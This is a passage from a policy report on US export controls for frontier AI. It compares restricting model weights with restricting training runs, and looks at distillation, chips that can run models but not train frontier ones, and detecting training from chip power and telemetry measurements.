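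In the third case, a tenant rents 20,000 H100s, signs a statement that it will run a customer-service model, and trains a new model instead. It can pass 10^26 FLOP in 146 days. Because the operator collected the statement, it is in breach only if it ignored a warning sign, such as the tenant having no customers. Once the operator learns about the training, it has to stop the run and hold the weights, but the tenant may have already copied them elsewhere. BIS could put the tenant on the Entity List, but that would matter little to a front company with no other business. Stricter liability would give the operator more reason to investigate, but the operator would still need a way to find out what the chips were doing before day 146.

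## Is it better to control trained model weights than training?

A government that worries about powerful AI models can restrict the training that produces them or the export of the finished weights. The United States tried the second approach in January 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule added model weights to the Commerce Control List, but BIS removed them in November 2026 without having enforced the control.

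Training is the better main target for a condition in a chip license, because a frontier run takes weeks or months on hardware that officials can locate, while copying the trained weights takes minutes. But a ban on training by foreign licensees does not protect models that American companies train at home and store abroad.

### Which weights the control covered

The new entry on the list, 4E091, covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls the restrictions the first of their kind. The operation count included pretraining and all later training, but not collecting and preparing data. Training a model with 800 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the entry would have covered that model, which we will use as an example throughout the chapter. The training takes 176 days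 on 20,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used training computation as a stand-in for capability because models trained with more of it generally perform better. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because companies already stored models below that level around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones, so controlling them would have achieved little. BIS expected models above the threshold to make it much easier to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Access to the weights also makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards.

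Sending such weights to any country required a license unless an exception applied. BIS would normally refuse a license if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the United States and 18 allied countries. BIS said it was this strict because a single leak, for example to a terrorist group, could do extreme harm, and nobody could prevent further copying afterwards.

### The exclusions for open models

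The entry did not cover weights that a developer had published. In January 2025 BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models less capable than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of open release, for instance to small companies and independent safety researchers, outweighed the risks for the time being.

Developers often train an open model further and keep the result private. The entry covered such a model only if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. BIS's introduction to the rule gave the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the regulation itself used 2.5 × 10^25. If a company added 2.2 × 10^25 operations to an open model trained with 8 × 10^25, for a total of 1.02 × 10^26, the new weights would be controlled under the introduction's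 figure but not the regulation's.

The 25 percent test also allowed more additional training as open models grew. The entry did not specify which model's training operations the percentage was based on, but a parallel term for validated data centers used the original model's. On that reading, a company could add 1.25 × 10^26 operations to an open model trained with 5 × 10^26 and keep the result outside the control. A closed model trained from scratch with that many operations would exceed the threshold.

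A second exclusion exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than someone would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks. In the introduction, BIS described this as an exclusion for closed models that were no better than the best open one, but the test compared computation. A developer with better secret methods could therefore have trained a model that beat every open one and still qualified for the exclusion. BIS believed that closed developers had such methods.

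This second exclusion would have narrowed the control as open models improved. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, though the gap depends on the benchmarks and may have changed since. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year and published methods are as efficient as secret ones, a three-month lag would exempt any closed model trained with less than about 70 percent of the computation of the largest run, leaving only a handful of models under control. With a 12-month lag, the threshold would be 25 percent.

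### Weights made abroad and the storage terms

BIS also wanted to control models that foreign companies trained on American technology, so it wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights. The rule treated a data center as a factory whose product was the model. If the data center's major components included advanced chips subject to the EAR, the weights were subject to the EAR too, wherever their owner sent them. They remained so even if the model was later fine-tuned on other chips.

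License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) allowed some transfers of model weights without a license application. The recipient or its ultimate parent had to be headquartered in the United States or an allied country, but the recipient could store the weights anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. A French company could have stored an American model in its data center in Brazil, but a Brazilian company could not have used the exception even for a data center in France.

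Wherever the recipient stored the weights, the facility had to meet security terms, with compliance due by January 2026:

- An accredited outside assessor had to certify every year that the facility met strict federal security standards. The server area could have no windows, and the facility needed either roving guards at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
- The recipient had to vet staff with unescorted access and exclude, for example, anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of an arms-embargoed country.
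- The weights had to be on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data, and the recipient had to limit how fast information could leave through each connection to them.

If a connection was fast enough to leak the whole model within six months, the recipient could offer access through it only by a narrow, well-defined interface, such as one for sending questions and receiving answers. At 16 bits per weight, the 800-billion-parameter model occupies 1.6 terabytes, which can be sent in six months at only about 100 kilobytes a second. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 25,000 tokens a second, which a popular chatbot could easily exceed. The limit therefore couldn't simply block all traffic above that speed, and the operator had to make sure that the traffic contained answers and not weights.

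### How the control ended

Just before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce it. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists the control on model weights among the provisions affected.

*BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025) reports that BIS complained the rule burdened industry, stifled innovation and angered countries it treated as "second-tier." *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (Nikakhtar, 2025) says American AI companies and allied governments had also warned that the rule could weaken competitiveness. These objections were to the rule as a whole, and most of them fit the limits on chips better than the control on weights, so they are weak evidence that a control on weights alone would be unworkable.

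The entry stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, the government's chief auditor, in November 2025 whether Commerce's press release announcing the rescission was itself a rule, which federal law would have required Commerce to submit to Congress. BIS's plans for a replacement also left it unclear whether the weights control would remain. In the government's regulatory agenda, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS announced only that it would rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule.

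Morrison Foerster confirms that the November 2026 rule removed 4E091. The rule kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for chips, but the one for weights no longer covers anything. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that BIS noted in the new rule that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced." So there is no record of how companies would have complied or whether BIS could have detected a violation.

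No general US control on exporting weights appears to have replaced it. The closest current restriction is in the January 2026 policy on H200 sales to China, which limits passing on weights.

### What officials could see and stop

The table compares the two kinds of control for the 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP model.

| | Control on exporting weights | Control on training |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | When someone sends the finished model to another country or user | Before and during the run |
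| Time to notice a violation | About 21 minutes, to copy 1.6 terabytes at 10 gigabits a second | 176 days on 20,000 H100s |
| What officials could observe | A large, usually encrypted data transfer | Chips, power use and each customer's chip-hours |
| Who has to comply | Anyone who holds the weights | The data center operator and its tenants |
| Theft | Storage security can help; the license requirement cannot | No protection for models trained elsewhere |
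| Open release | Ends the control | Ban still applies, but nobody can recall a published model |

Timing matters most, because an inspector who finds a prohibited training run on day 60 can still stop it before the model is finished. By the time an inspector finds out about a prohibited transfer of weights, it is almost certainly too late to do anything but punish the sender.

A control on training also has the advantage that data center operators have to comply with it, and BIS can threaten to cut off their supply of chips. A control on weights would apply to the developer, and a developer abroad that has finished its model and rented all its chips may need nothing more from the United States.

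However, BIS has firmer legal authority over weights. Export controls normally cover transmissions across a border, such as emailing a file to another country. BIS's authority over rented computing is disputed, though a condition in a chip license avoids some of this problem because the recipient accepts the condition to get the chips.

Open release is an even more serious problem for controls on weights. Under the 2025 rule, a company that could not get a license to send its model to a Chinese customer could have published the weights and let the customer download them. This would also have given the model to all its competitors, so few companies would have done it just to serve one customer. But a developer that planned to publish anyway would have faced no obstacle. A ban on training, by contrast, applies before anyone decides whether to publish.

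### Distillation

The previous chapter described distillation as a problem for counting computation. It also weakens a control on weights, because the developer imitates a stronger model without obtaining that model's weights.

BIS tried to address this in the counting rules for 4E091. If more than ten percent of a new model's training operations used unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer had to count the operations that generated the data toward the new model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all of that model's training operations too.

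Training a 50-billion-parameter student model on 5 trillion tokens takes 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.5 percent of the threshold. If our 800-billion-parameter model wrote a fifth of those tokens, generating that fifth would take another 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the larger model's training brings the total to about 1.23 × 10^26 FLOP, so the student would be controlled. If the larger model wrote only 8 percent of the tokens, the total would include only the student's own 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the student would be exempt.

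A developer could easily stay within the exemption. It could train mostly on ordinary text and use the stronger model's answers only for a small amount of fine-tuning at the end. It could also use a data set of outputs someone else had published, since the ten percent test ignored published data.

BIS would also have had trouble proving a violation, because a model's answers look much like any other text once they are in a training set. The rule placed no new restrictions on using controlled models over the internet, so a foreign developer could have collected the answers through an ordinary account.

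A limit on training is no more effective against this student model, because training it takes only about two months on 758 H100s, roughly the threshold in the November 2026 rule. The company that runs the stronger model is better able to intervene, since it can see when a customer requests millions of answers that look like training material. Distillation lets a developer follow the frontier cheaply but not move ahead of it, because the student depends on access to a better model and will usually be weaker.

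### Arguments for each control and for both

In the Diffusion Rule, BIS made the strongest case for controlling weights. A hostile government or terrorist group would need a model's weights, no matter who trained it. A control on weights can also be narrow, leaving companies free to train models and foreign customers free to use a controlled model over the internet. It is the more relevant protection when an American company trains a model in Texas and stores it in the Gulf, because no condition on foreign training would apply.

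The case for focusing on training extends O'Gara and colleagues' argument that chips are easier to control than data and algorithms. Weights are as easy to copy as other data, so the same argument favors acting before they exist. Since November 2026, BIS has largely followed this approach by restricting who can use large numbers of chips and dropping the control on weights. But it has not published an argument that weights are the wrong thing to control.

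In 2025 BIS argued for controlling both, because a country of concern could get a frontier model either by training one or by obtaining someone else's weights, and controlling only one route would leave the other open. The Diffusion Rule therefore also barred companies with validated status from training a model covered by 4E091 outside the United States and its allies without BIS's permission, or renting out chips for such training to companies headquartered outside those countries. The chip limits described earlier would have let a validated company in India reach 10^26 FLOP within months, but this term would have forbidden it. It was the closest any published US rule has come to an outright ban on frontier training.

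The two controls fail in different circumstances, which is a persuasive reason to use both. But distillation gets around both, and open release also gets around the weights control. The benefit of adding a weights control therefore depends on how far the best closed models stay ahead of open ones. If the lead is a year, protecting the weights delays others considerably, but a three-month delay may not justify an elaborate licensing system, though protecting the weights against theft would still be worthwhile.

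### A subsidiary sends its model to its parent

Suppose a subsidiary in Malaysia trains the 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP model on chips exported under a US license. It keeps the model private, no open model is as good, and it wants to send the weights to its parent company. Suppose also that the license has no other condition on weights and that nobody involved has ties to weapons or military intelligence. The table shows what would happen under the 2025 rule, under the rules since November 2026, and under the specimen clause from the previous chapter.

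| Parent's headquarters | 2025 rule as written | Since November 19, 2026 | Specimen clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | No license needed if the storage site meets the security terms | No license needed for the weights | The training broke the limit; BIS decides what happens to the weights |
| India | License needed; BIS presumes that it will refuse | No license needed for the weights | Same |
| China | License needed; BIS presumes that it will refuse | No license needed for the weights, but one needed for the chips | Same |

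Under the 2025 rule, the answer depended mainly on the parent company's nationality. If the subsidiary of the Indian or Chinese company had rented the chips, its cloud provider also had to respond to a warning sign that BIS had added for such cases. The provider was expected to ask whether the subsidiary planned to export the model and, if so, to apply for a license or tell the subsidiary to get one. A provider that ignored the warning sign risked aiding a violation.

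Today the Chinese parent runs into difficulty earlier, because its subsidiary needs far more than 758 H100s and someone has to get a license before it can use them. Before November 2026, Chinese companies could often rent such chips abroad, although BIS now disputes that this was always legal. Because the weights control was not enforced, a company that trained a model this way could have taken the weights back to China.

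The 2025 rule also left a gap when training was split between countries. The Malaysian subsidiary could train a model to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, send it to India, and let its parent add 3 × 10^25 there. The rule would not have covered the transfer, because the model was still below 10^26 FLOP when it crossed the border. Under the specimen clause, training in both countries counts toward the total, so the subsidiary would be in breach if it knew or had reason to know of the plan.

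A chip license could deal with this more directly with a term on weights. For example, it could require BIS's permission before anyone sends a model trained with more than 10^25 operations on the licensed chips to a party not named in the application. Such a term would resemble the January 2026 policy on H200s and would cover the unfinished model. Unlike the 2025 rule, it would also cover publication, so open-weight developers would probably object. A data center operator would also struggle to enforce it against a tenant. The operator can measure how much data the tenant sends out without reading it, but that wouldn't distinguish a 1.6-terabyte model from an encrypted backup of the same size.

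## Can exported chips be allowed to run models but not to train frontier ones?

A license condition forbids a licensee from doing something its chips can do. A government could instead export chips that run models well but train large ones badly, or require data centers to connect ordinary chips in a way that has the same effect.

This is only partly possible. A strict cap on the connections between small groups of chips would probably make pretraining a frontier model impractical, even with the most efficient methods published by 2026. But it would not stop a developer from using the same chips for the inference that reinforcement learning requires. Slow arithmetic alone, as in Nvidia's H20, is a weak barrier because a buyer can compensate by using more chips.

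### The case for selling inference chips

Under this strategy, American companies sell chips abroad for inference while the United States and its allies keep frontier training for themselves. The sales bring in revenue and make foreign developers rely on American hardware and software. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, said in July 2025 that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. If the United States refuses to sell, buyers may turn to Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei, helping those companies pay for their next chips.

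Baker, Kulp and colleagues make a more careful version of the argument in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They point out that export controls on whole countries block harmless uses along with military ones. If officials could verify how buyers use exported chips, American companies could earn more while the controls still served their purpose. But Baker and colleagues expect that determined governments could get around the technical verification methods until researchers make substantial progress.

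The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued in April 2025 against selling inference chips to China. Its best argument is that developers now use inference in making frontier models, so a chip that is good at inference also helps with training. IFP also thought the sales would leave American buyers with fewer chips, because Nvidia could already sell every chip it could make. It doubted that Huawei could fill the gap soon. Huawei perhaps had enough stockpiled components to make a million of its best chip, which reportedly had about 60 percent of the H100's inference performance.

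Later in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20. This suggests they took the risk of dependence seriously, but also that selling chips may not be enough to create dependence.

### What each workload needs from a chip

How well a chip suits a task depends mainly on how fast it does arithmetic, how fast it reads from its memory (its memory bandwidth), and how fast it exchanges data with other chips.

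Training needs a lot of arithmetic and fast connections between chips. In the simplest method for training on many chips, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. After every batch, the groups have to average their gradients, the corrections they have calculated for each weight, before they can continue. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) identifies these connections as the main difference between data center chips and consumer ones. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other chips, while a gaming card of the same generation can exchange only 64. Even with fast connections, chips would start to lose significant time waiting for data in three-month runs above about 10^28 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024).

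Inference needs fast memory. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the weights that the token passes through, plus stored data about the conversation so far. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, notes that with long texts this can make memory bandwidth the bottleneck. But the chips that hold one copy of a model need fast connections only to each other, because only the users' text and the model's answers pass between them and the outside world.

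### The H20

The United States first tried to restrict training by limiting the speed of connections between exported chips. In October 2022, BIS began to require a license to sell chips to China if they combined fast arithmetic with connections of 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with its connections cut to 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

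In October 2023, BIS dropped its test for the speed of connections between chips and instead limited arithmetic speed, both in total and per unit of chip area. These limits were meant to keep Chinese companies from buying chips suited to frontier training. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose total processing performance (TPP, the measure of arithmetic speed) was 2,368, just below one of the new thresholds of 2,400. Because the limits did not cover memory bandwidth or connections between chips, Nvidia could give the H20 faster memory than the H100 and full-speed connections.

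| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 148 trillion | 989 trillion |
| Memory | 96 gigabytes | 80 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 terabytes a second | 3.35 terabytes a second |
| Connection to other chips | 900 gigabytes a second | 900 gigabytes a second |
| Chip-days for 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent of peak speed | 19.5 million | 2.9 million |

IFP found that the H20 was 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference, because it reads a model's weights from memory faster. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, occupies 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read all of it in 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 in 21, so the H20 generates each token about 20 percent faster for a single user. However, one reading of the weights can serve many users at once. Ignoring the data stored for each conversation, the H20 would reach its arithmetic limit at about 37 users and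 the H100 at about 300. An operator serving many users with short texts would therefore still prefer the H100.

The H20 is nearly seven times slower than the H100 at training, but three Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion. Together, these chips can do as much arithmetic as about 195,000 H100s. They could perform 10^26 FLOP in 15 days in a single cluster, and 100,000 of them could do it in about 196 days.

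A separate rule should have prevented such clusters. Chips that were otherwise free to export needed a license if they were going into a Chinese supercomputer, which the EAR define by computing power within a given volume. IFP calculated that a data center would reach the limit with about 2,700 H20s. To comply, the buyers would have had to spread their order over some 500 sites, which IFP considered unlikely. IFP also suspected that one of the buyers, Tencent, had already broken the rule, because Tencent's own reports suggested that it had trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. IFP estimated that a cluster below the limit would have needed at least four months to train the model.

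That estimate seems reasonable. Tencent reported that the model used about 52 billion parameters per token and was trained on 7 trillion tokens of text, which gives 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 160 days on 2,700 H20s. But the breach is an inference, because Tencent didn't disclose how long the training took.

The US government told Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a license to export the H20 to China, and agreed in July to grant licenses. Since January 2026, BIS has also considered sales of the H200, which trains about as fast as the H100. US export policy towards China therefore no longer depends on chips being bad at training.

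### Small pods with a slow connection

An operator can also make fast chips unsuitable for large training runs by limiting the connections between them. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data center into pods of, for example, 128 chips. Chips within a pod communicate at full speed, but the connection between the pod and everything else carries only 1 megabit per second.

The example uses Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters. A pod of 128 H100s that only reads users' text takes in at most about 85 kilobytes a second, so the cap leaves enough room for inference. A single pod would need more than 60 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, which is too long to train a frontier model. The developer would have to combine many pods, which would have to exchange gradients over the capped connections.

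In the ordinary method, each pod calculates its gradients for one batch in about 6.2 seconds. At 16 bits per gradient, it then has to send about 810 gigabytes and receive as much back:

810 gigabytes ÷ 125 kilobytes a second = 6.5 million seconds, or 75 days

A developer could reduce the amount of data its pods have to send. Scher and Thiergart assume that it compresses the gradients to a hundredth of their size and exchanges them only once every 100 batches. A pod then has to send 8.1 gigabytes for roughly every ten minutes of training, and sending that much under the cap takes 18 hours. Training would still be about 100 times slower than without the cap, so a run that would otherwise take 146 days would take about 40 years.

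The developer could also divide the model by layers, so that each pod holds a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next pod. These results are much smaller than the gradients. But even for a model designed to keep them small, the connection would carry the results for only 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression, whereas Meta trained Llama at 2.6 million.

The cap does create some problems for honest operators:

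- Loading a new model into a pod would also take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that allows full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Pods could use this period to exchange gradients too, so a license should allow only incoming data at full speed.
- Models that produce images or video may exceed the cap.
- Some operators need larger pods. DeepSeek has described a setup that generates text on groups of 320 chips.

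Inspectors would check the cables and switches in person and use cameras between visits. They might also require a metal enclosure around each pod to block hidden radio links. They would not need to see code or data. Scher and Thiergart think the equipment could be ready in less than two years. But the operator could expel the inspectors and reconnect the chips within days.

A more permanent version would build the limit into the chips. Kulp and colleagues proposed in 2024 that each chip communicate at high speed only with a fixed set of other chips, chosen at manufacture. The limit would hold without inspections, as long as nobody could tamper with the chips. But it can't be added to chips already sold, and it would make broken chips harder to replace and pods harder to resize.

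### Training across distant sites

Researchers have been working on training over slow connections for other reasons, such as using spare chips in different places. Most of their methods build on DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. In DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then combine their weight changes into one update and continue from the result.

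In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed the need for the sites to wait for each other. Each site sends a small part of its model at every step and keeps training while a central program merges the parts that have arrived. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model with volunteers who could join or leave at any time. Each volunteer sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes to the model, rounded to 2 bits, and saved the rest for later rounds.

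| Training run | Parameters | Sites | Connection | Loss of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 | Internet | Chips idle 18 percent of the time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20, with at least 8 chips each | 500 megabits a second in, 110 out | Chips idle 5.5 percent of the time |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 12 billion | 8 groups of chips in four US regions | 2 to 5 gigabits a second | About as fast as at a single site |

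The connection speeds in the last row come from Google DeepMind (2026). The ordinary method was 10 to 20 times slower on the same network, though Douillard and colleagues call this comparison somewhat contrived because they had not reserved extra bandwidth for that method.

The connection speeds for Covenant-72B may be too low. Each volunteer's update is about 2 gigabytes, so receiving 19 of them at 500 megabits a second would take about ten minutes. Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds for the whole exchange, which would fit if the 500-megabit limit applied to each chip rather than to each group of eight.

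The resulting models seem to be about as good as those from ordinary training. Douillard and colleagues found no consistent difference in models of up to 9 billion parameters. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B did worse on several other tests. The comparison is rough because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the two models were trained on different data.

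Keeping chips at separate sites is therefore a weak barrier to frontier training. If 20,000 H100s need 146 days for 10^26 FLOP at one site, they would need about 155 days across several sites with Covenant-72B's share of idle time, or 178 with INTELLECT-1's. A developer trying to avoid a ban would accept either delay.

But nobody has publicly shown that this works at the frontier. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a two-hundredth of 10^26. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that DiLoCo's exchanges still need a lot of bandwidth and work badly when participants are slow or fail. The paper's proposed improvement has been tested only on models of up to about a billion parameters.

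The 1-megabit cap would be far slower than any of these connections. Under it, a pod using Covenant-72B's method would need more than four hours to send its update after each 20 minutes of training, and three and a half days to receive the updates from 19 other pods. Scher and Thiergart's calculation allowed for a 10,000-fold reduction in communication. Covenant-72B achieved about a 2,200-fold reduction, measured the same way, so a cap set in 2024 would still work, though BIS would have to check this regularly.

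### Training that consists mostly of inference

The cap does much less against reinforcement learning, because generating the attempts is inference. With 2 operations per parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on it, as before, a developer that trains on a fraction f of the text it generates spends this share of its operations on inference:

2 ÷ (2 + 6f) = 1 ÷ (1 + 3f)

Inference makes up 25 percent of the computation if the developer trains on every attempt and 77 percent if it trains on only the best tenth. Its share of chip time is higher because inference uses the chips less efficiently. With Scher and Thiergart's illustrative figures of 20 percent of peak speed for inference and 40 percent for training, that share is 40 percent in the first case and 87 percent in the second. Developers of leading models rarely publish the real proportions.

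The attempts are ordinary text, so they pass easily through a capped connection. Suppose a developer has 1,000 capped pods, or 128,000 H100s, and wants a model the size of Llama 3.1 to generate 20 trillion tokens of attempts. At the speed Meta reported, each pod would generate 8,000 tokens a second and send out about 17 kilobytes a second, well below the cap, and the pods would finish in 29 days. To train on the best tenth of the attempts in the same time, the developer would need only about 4,800 uncapped H100s, which it might already have at home.

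The pods would need updated weights as the model improved. If operators could load a model at full speed every 48 hours, the pods would get about 14 updates in four weeks. Attempts from an outdated model are less useful for training the new one, but developers already accept some delay. In 2025 Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, trained a 32-billion-parameter model in much this way, with chips in many places generating the attempts and a central cluster updating the weights.

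A license could limit how often a pod may load new weights, perhaps to once a month. Many commercial services could operate under that limit, but it would severely hamper reinforcement learning. It would not stop a developer from generating synthetic data, which can be done for months with the same model. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that if producing such data came to dominate the cost of training, their cap might no longer slow training much. The specimen clause from earlier counts this inference towards the training limit, but enforcing it requires finding out where the generated text goes.

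### What inference capacity is worth to a rival

Inference chips are valuable even if they contribute nothing to training. The 1,000 pods in the example generate 8 million tokens a second. If one copy of the model works at 50 tokens a second, the pods could run 160,000 copies at once. A government could use those copies to search for weaknesses in foreign computer systems, and a company could use them to write software or do research. IFP also points out that newer models give better answers when they spend more computation on reasoning, so extra chips can partly compensate for a weaker model. But a rival still needs a good model to run, which it has to train, download or steal.

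Letting exported chips run models but not train frontier ones suits some countries better than others. Indian hospitals or banks can get most of what they want from AI through inference, so a cap on training would affect them little.

No cap can prevent a Chinese developer from using capped chips to run its models, which frees its unrestricted chips for training. Suppose it has 50,000 unrestricted chips and needs half of them to serve its customers. If it can import enough capped chips to take over that work, it can use all 50,000 for training.

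## Can training be recognized by measuring what the chips do?

Training a model and running one use a chip differently enough that an inspector can usually tell them apart by measuring the chip's power draw, memory or activity. In tests published in 2026, classifiers sorted recordings from single chips and small groups of chips with 97 or 98 percent accuracy, but they caught some kinds of disguised training much less reliably. Such measurements also don't show what a customer does with the text a model generates. An inspector can use them to decide which customers to question, but they would rarely be enough to prove that a customer broke the license.

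### What an operator or inspector can measure

A data center operator already collects most of the useful signals. Its billing system records how many chips each customer rents and for how long, and its management software can read counters built into every recent Nvidia chip. An inspector who doesn't trust the operator can clamp a sensor around the power cables or, as Baker and colleagues suggest, install a device that intercepts the data passing between chips.

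| Signal | Who can read it | Typical training | Typical inference | What it reveals about the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours billed | Operator | Many chips for weeks without a break | Chips added and released with demand | Spending and scale |
| Power draw | Operator, from the chip; inspector, from a separate sensor | Regular cycle | Irregular | Level of activity; possibly the model's design if sampled very fast |
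| Utilization counters | Operator | Steadily high | Rises and falls with users' requests | Busy and quiet hours |
| Memory use | Operator | Weights, corrections and records of past corrections | Weights and users' conversations | Rough size of the model |
| Traffic between chips | Operator, from network switches; inspector, from a tap | Large exchanges after every batch | Mostly within small groups of chips | Layout of the cluster; the model and data if someone reads the contents |

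During training, chips repeat the same step. They calculate corrections to the weights, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange them, which takes less. In a large run, thousands of chips do this together, so the power draw of the whole cluster rises and falls in a regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts the length of this cycle at about a second. Inference has no shared cycle, because requests arrive at different times and the software adds new ones to a batch as others finish.

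Inference also varies within a single request. A chip processes a user's whole prompt at once, which keeps it much busier with arithmetic than generating the answer one token at a time. Its power draw while processing long prompts can look more like that of training than that of generating answers.

Training a model takes more memory than running it because the chips have to store more than the weights. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion parameters occupies 16 gigabytes when it runs. Training it with the usual methods takes about 128 gigabytes, because the chips also store a correction for each weight, a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of past corrections. But a busy inference service fills its spare memory with data about users' conversations, so full memory is only weak evidence of training.

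Traffic between chips is a stronger sign, because only training requires separate copies of a model to exchange corrections. But *How to Catch a GPU* points out that this traffic stays on the data center's internal network, so an inspector has to get inside to measure it.

Chip-hours and hourly utilization would interest a customer's competitors, but they don't expose prompts or source code. A device that reads the traffic between chips could copy the model. Fast power measurements are less intrusive but still carry risks. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, note that other researchers have used chips' physical emissions to recover a model's architecture and weights. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless monitoring could also help governments expand surveillance. An inspector can reduce these risks by having the sensor report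 only its conclusion and delete the recording.

### What cloud providers can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist and colleagues, is an earlier account of what providers can observe. They considered it highly feasible for providers to keep records of customers and their activities, since providers already do so for billing and maintenance. They also thought providers could estimate how many operations a large job used and could probably recognize large-scale pretraining and inference. A provider could not check which code or data a customer used without inspecting them directly, though confidential computing might eventually change that.

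Under one proposal, a provider would act somewhat like a bank. It would compare a customer's actual use with what the customer had declared, ask for an explanation if the two didn't match, and refer serious cases to the government. Spot checks might be enough for low-risk customers, with continuous monitoring for riskier ones.

A provider's records cover only its own data centers, so they can't show that a customer has split a training run between several providers. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had systematically tested whether classifiers work on customers who try to deceive them. Researchers published such tests over the next few months.

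### Tests of workload classification

A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to sort new recordings into categories. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained one on nine of the chip's built-in counters, including power, temperature, memory use and utilization. Their classifier combines the votes of 400 decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests to the measurements.

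Gargiulo and Kulp instead used an outside current sensor, whose readings the operator's software can't falsify. They found that training is easiest to recognize when the chip updates the weights. This step depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, so the current briefly drops.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham looked for training in the power draw of a whole data center. Their program searches for a regular cycle and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down, for example because one overheated chip delays all the others. A cheap meter would be good enough if it took at least two readings a second, but a typical utility meter, which records once every 15 minutes, would miss the cycle.

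| Study | Chips | Work tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine models of chip, up to eight chips together | 867 training runs (421 of them disguised), 352 inference runs, 185 others | Sorted 98.2% of half-minute recordings correctly; mistook 3.06% of other work for training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | Fine-tuning and inference with 17 language models; 25 non-AI programs | Sorted 97% of five-second recordings correctly, for models missing from the classifier's training data |
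| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data center | One large training run or inference service, with smaller jobs in the background | Caught at least 96% of undisguised training in five minutes, with false alarms set at 1% |

These results are good, but the conditions were easier than in a real data center. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was more than 99 percent accurate on chip models absent from its training data, but that data apparently included the same programs running on other chips. Gargiulo and Kulp ensured that every recording of training contained at least one complete weight update. In the Llama example from the previous chapter, each batch took about 6.2 seconds, so a five-second recording would often miss the update, though an inspector could record for longer.

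In the simulated data center, the main job used 90 percent of the computing power. A data center with dozens of tenants would produce a more confusing signal. Kimpson and colleagues also acknowledge that their program detects a regular cycle, not training itself, so other machinery or software with a similar cycle would trigger it.

The studies provide little evidence about clusters of thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari think large training runs are easier to recognize because the chips have to exchange so much data. Their classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread over several chips, which is encouraging, but eight chips are a very small fraction of the number in a 20,000-chip run.

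### Disguised training

A licensee or tenant can change how it runs a training job so that the measurements look more like permitted work. Scher and Thiergart expected that many verification methods would be hard to make robust against such deception.

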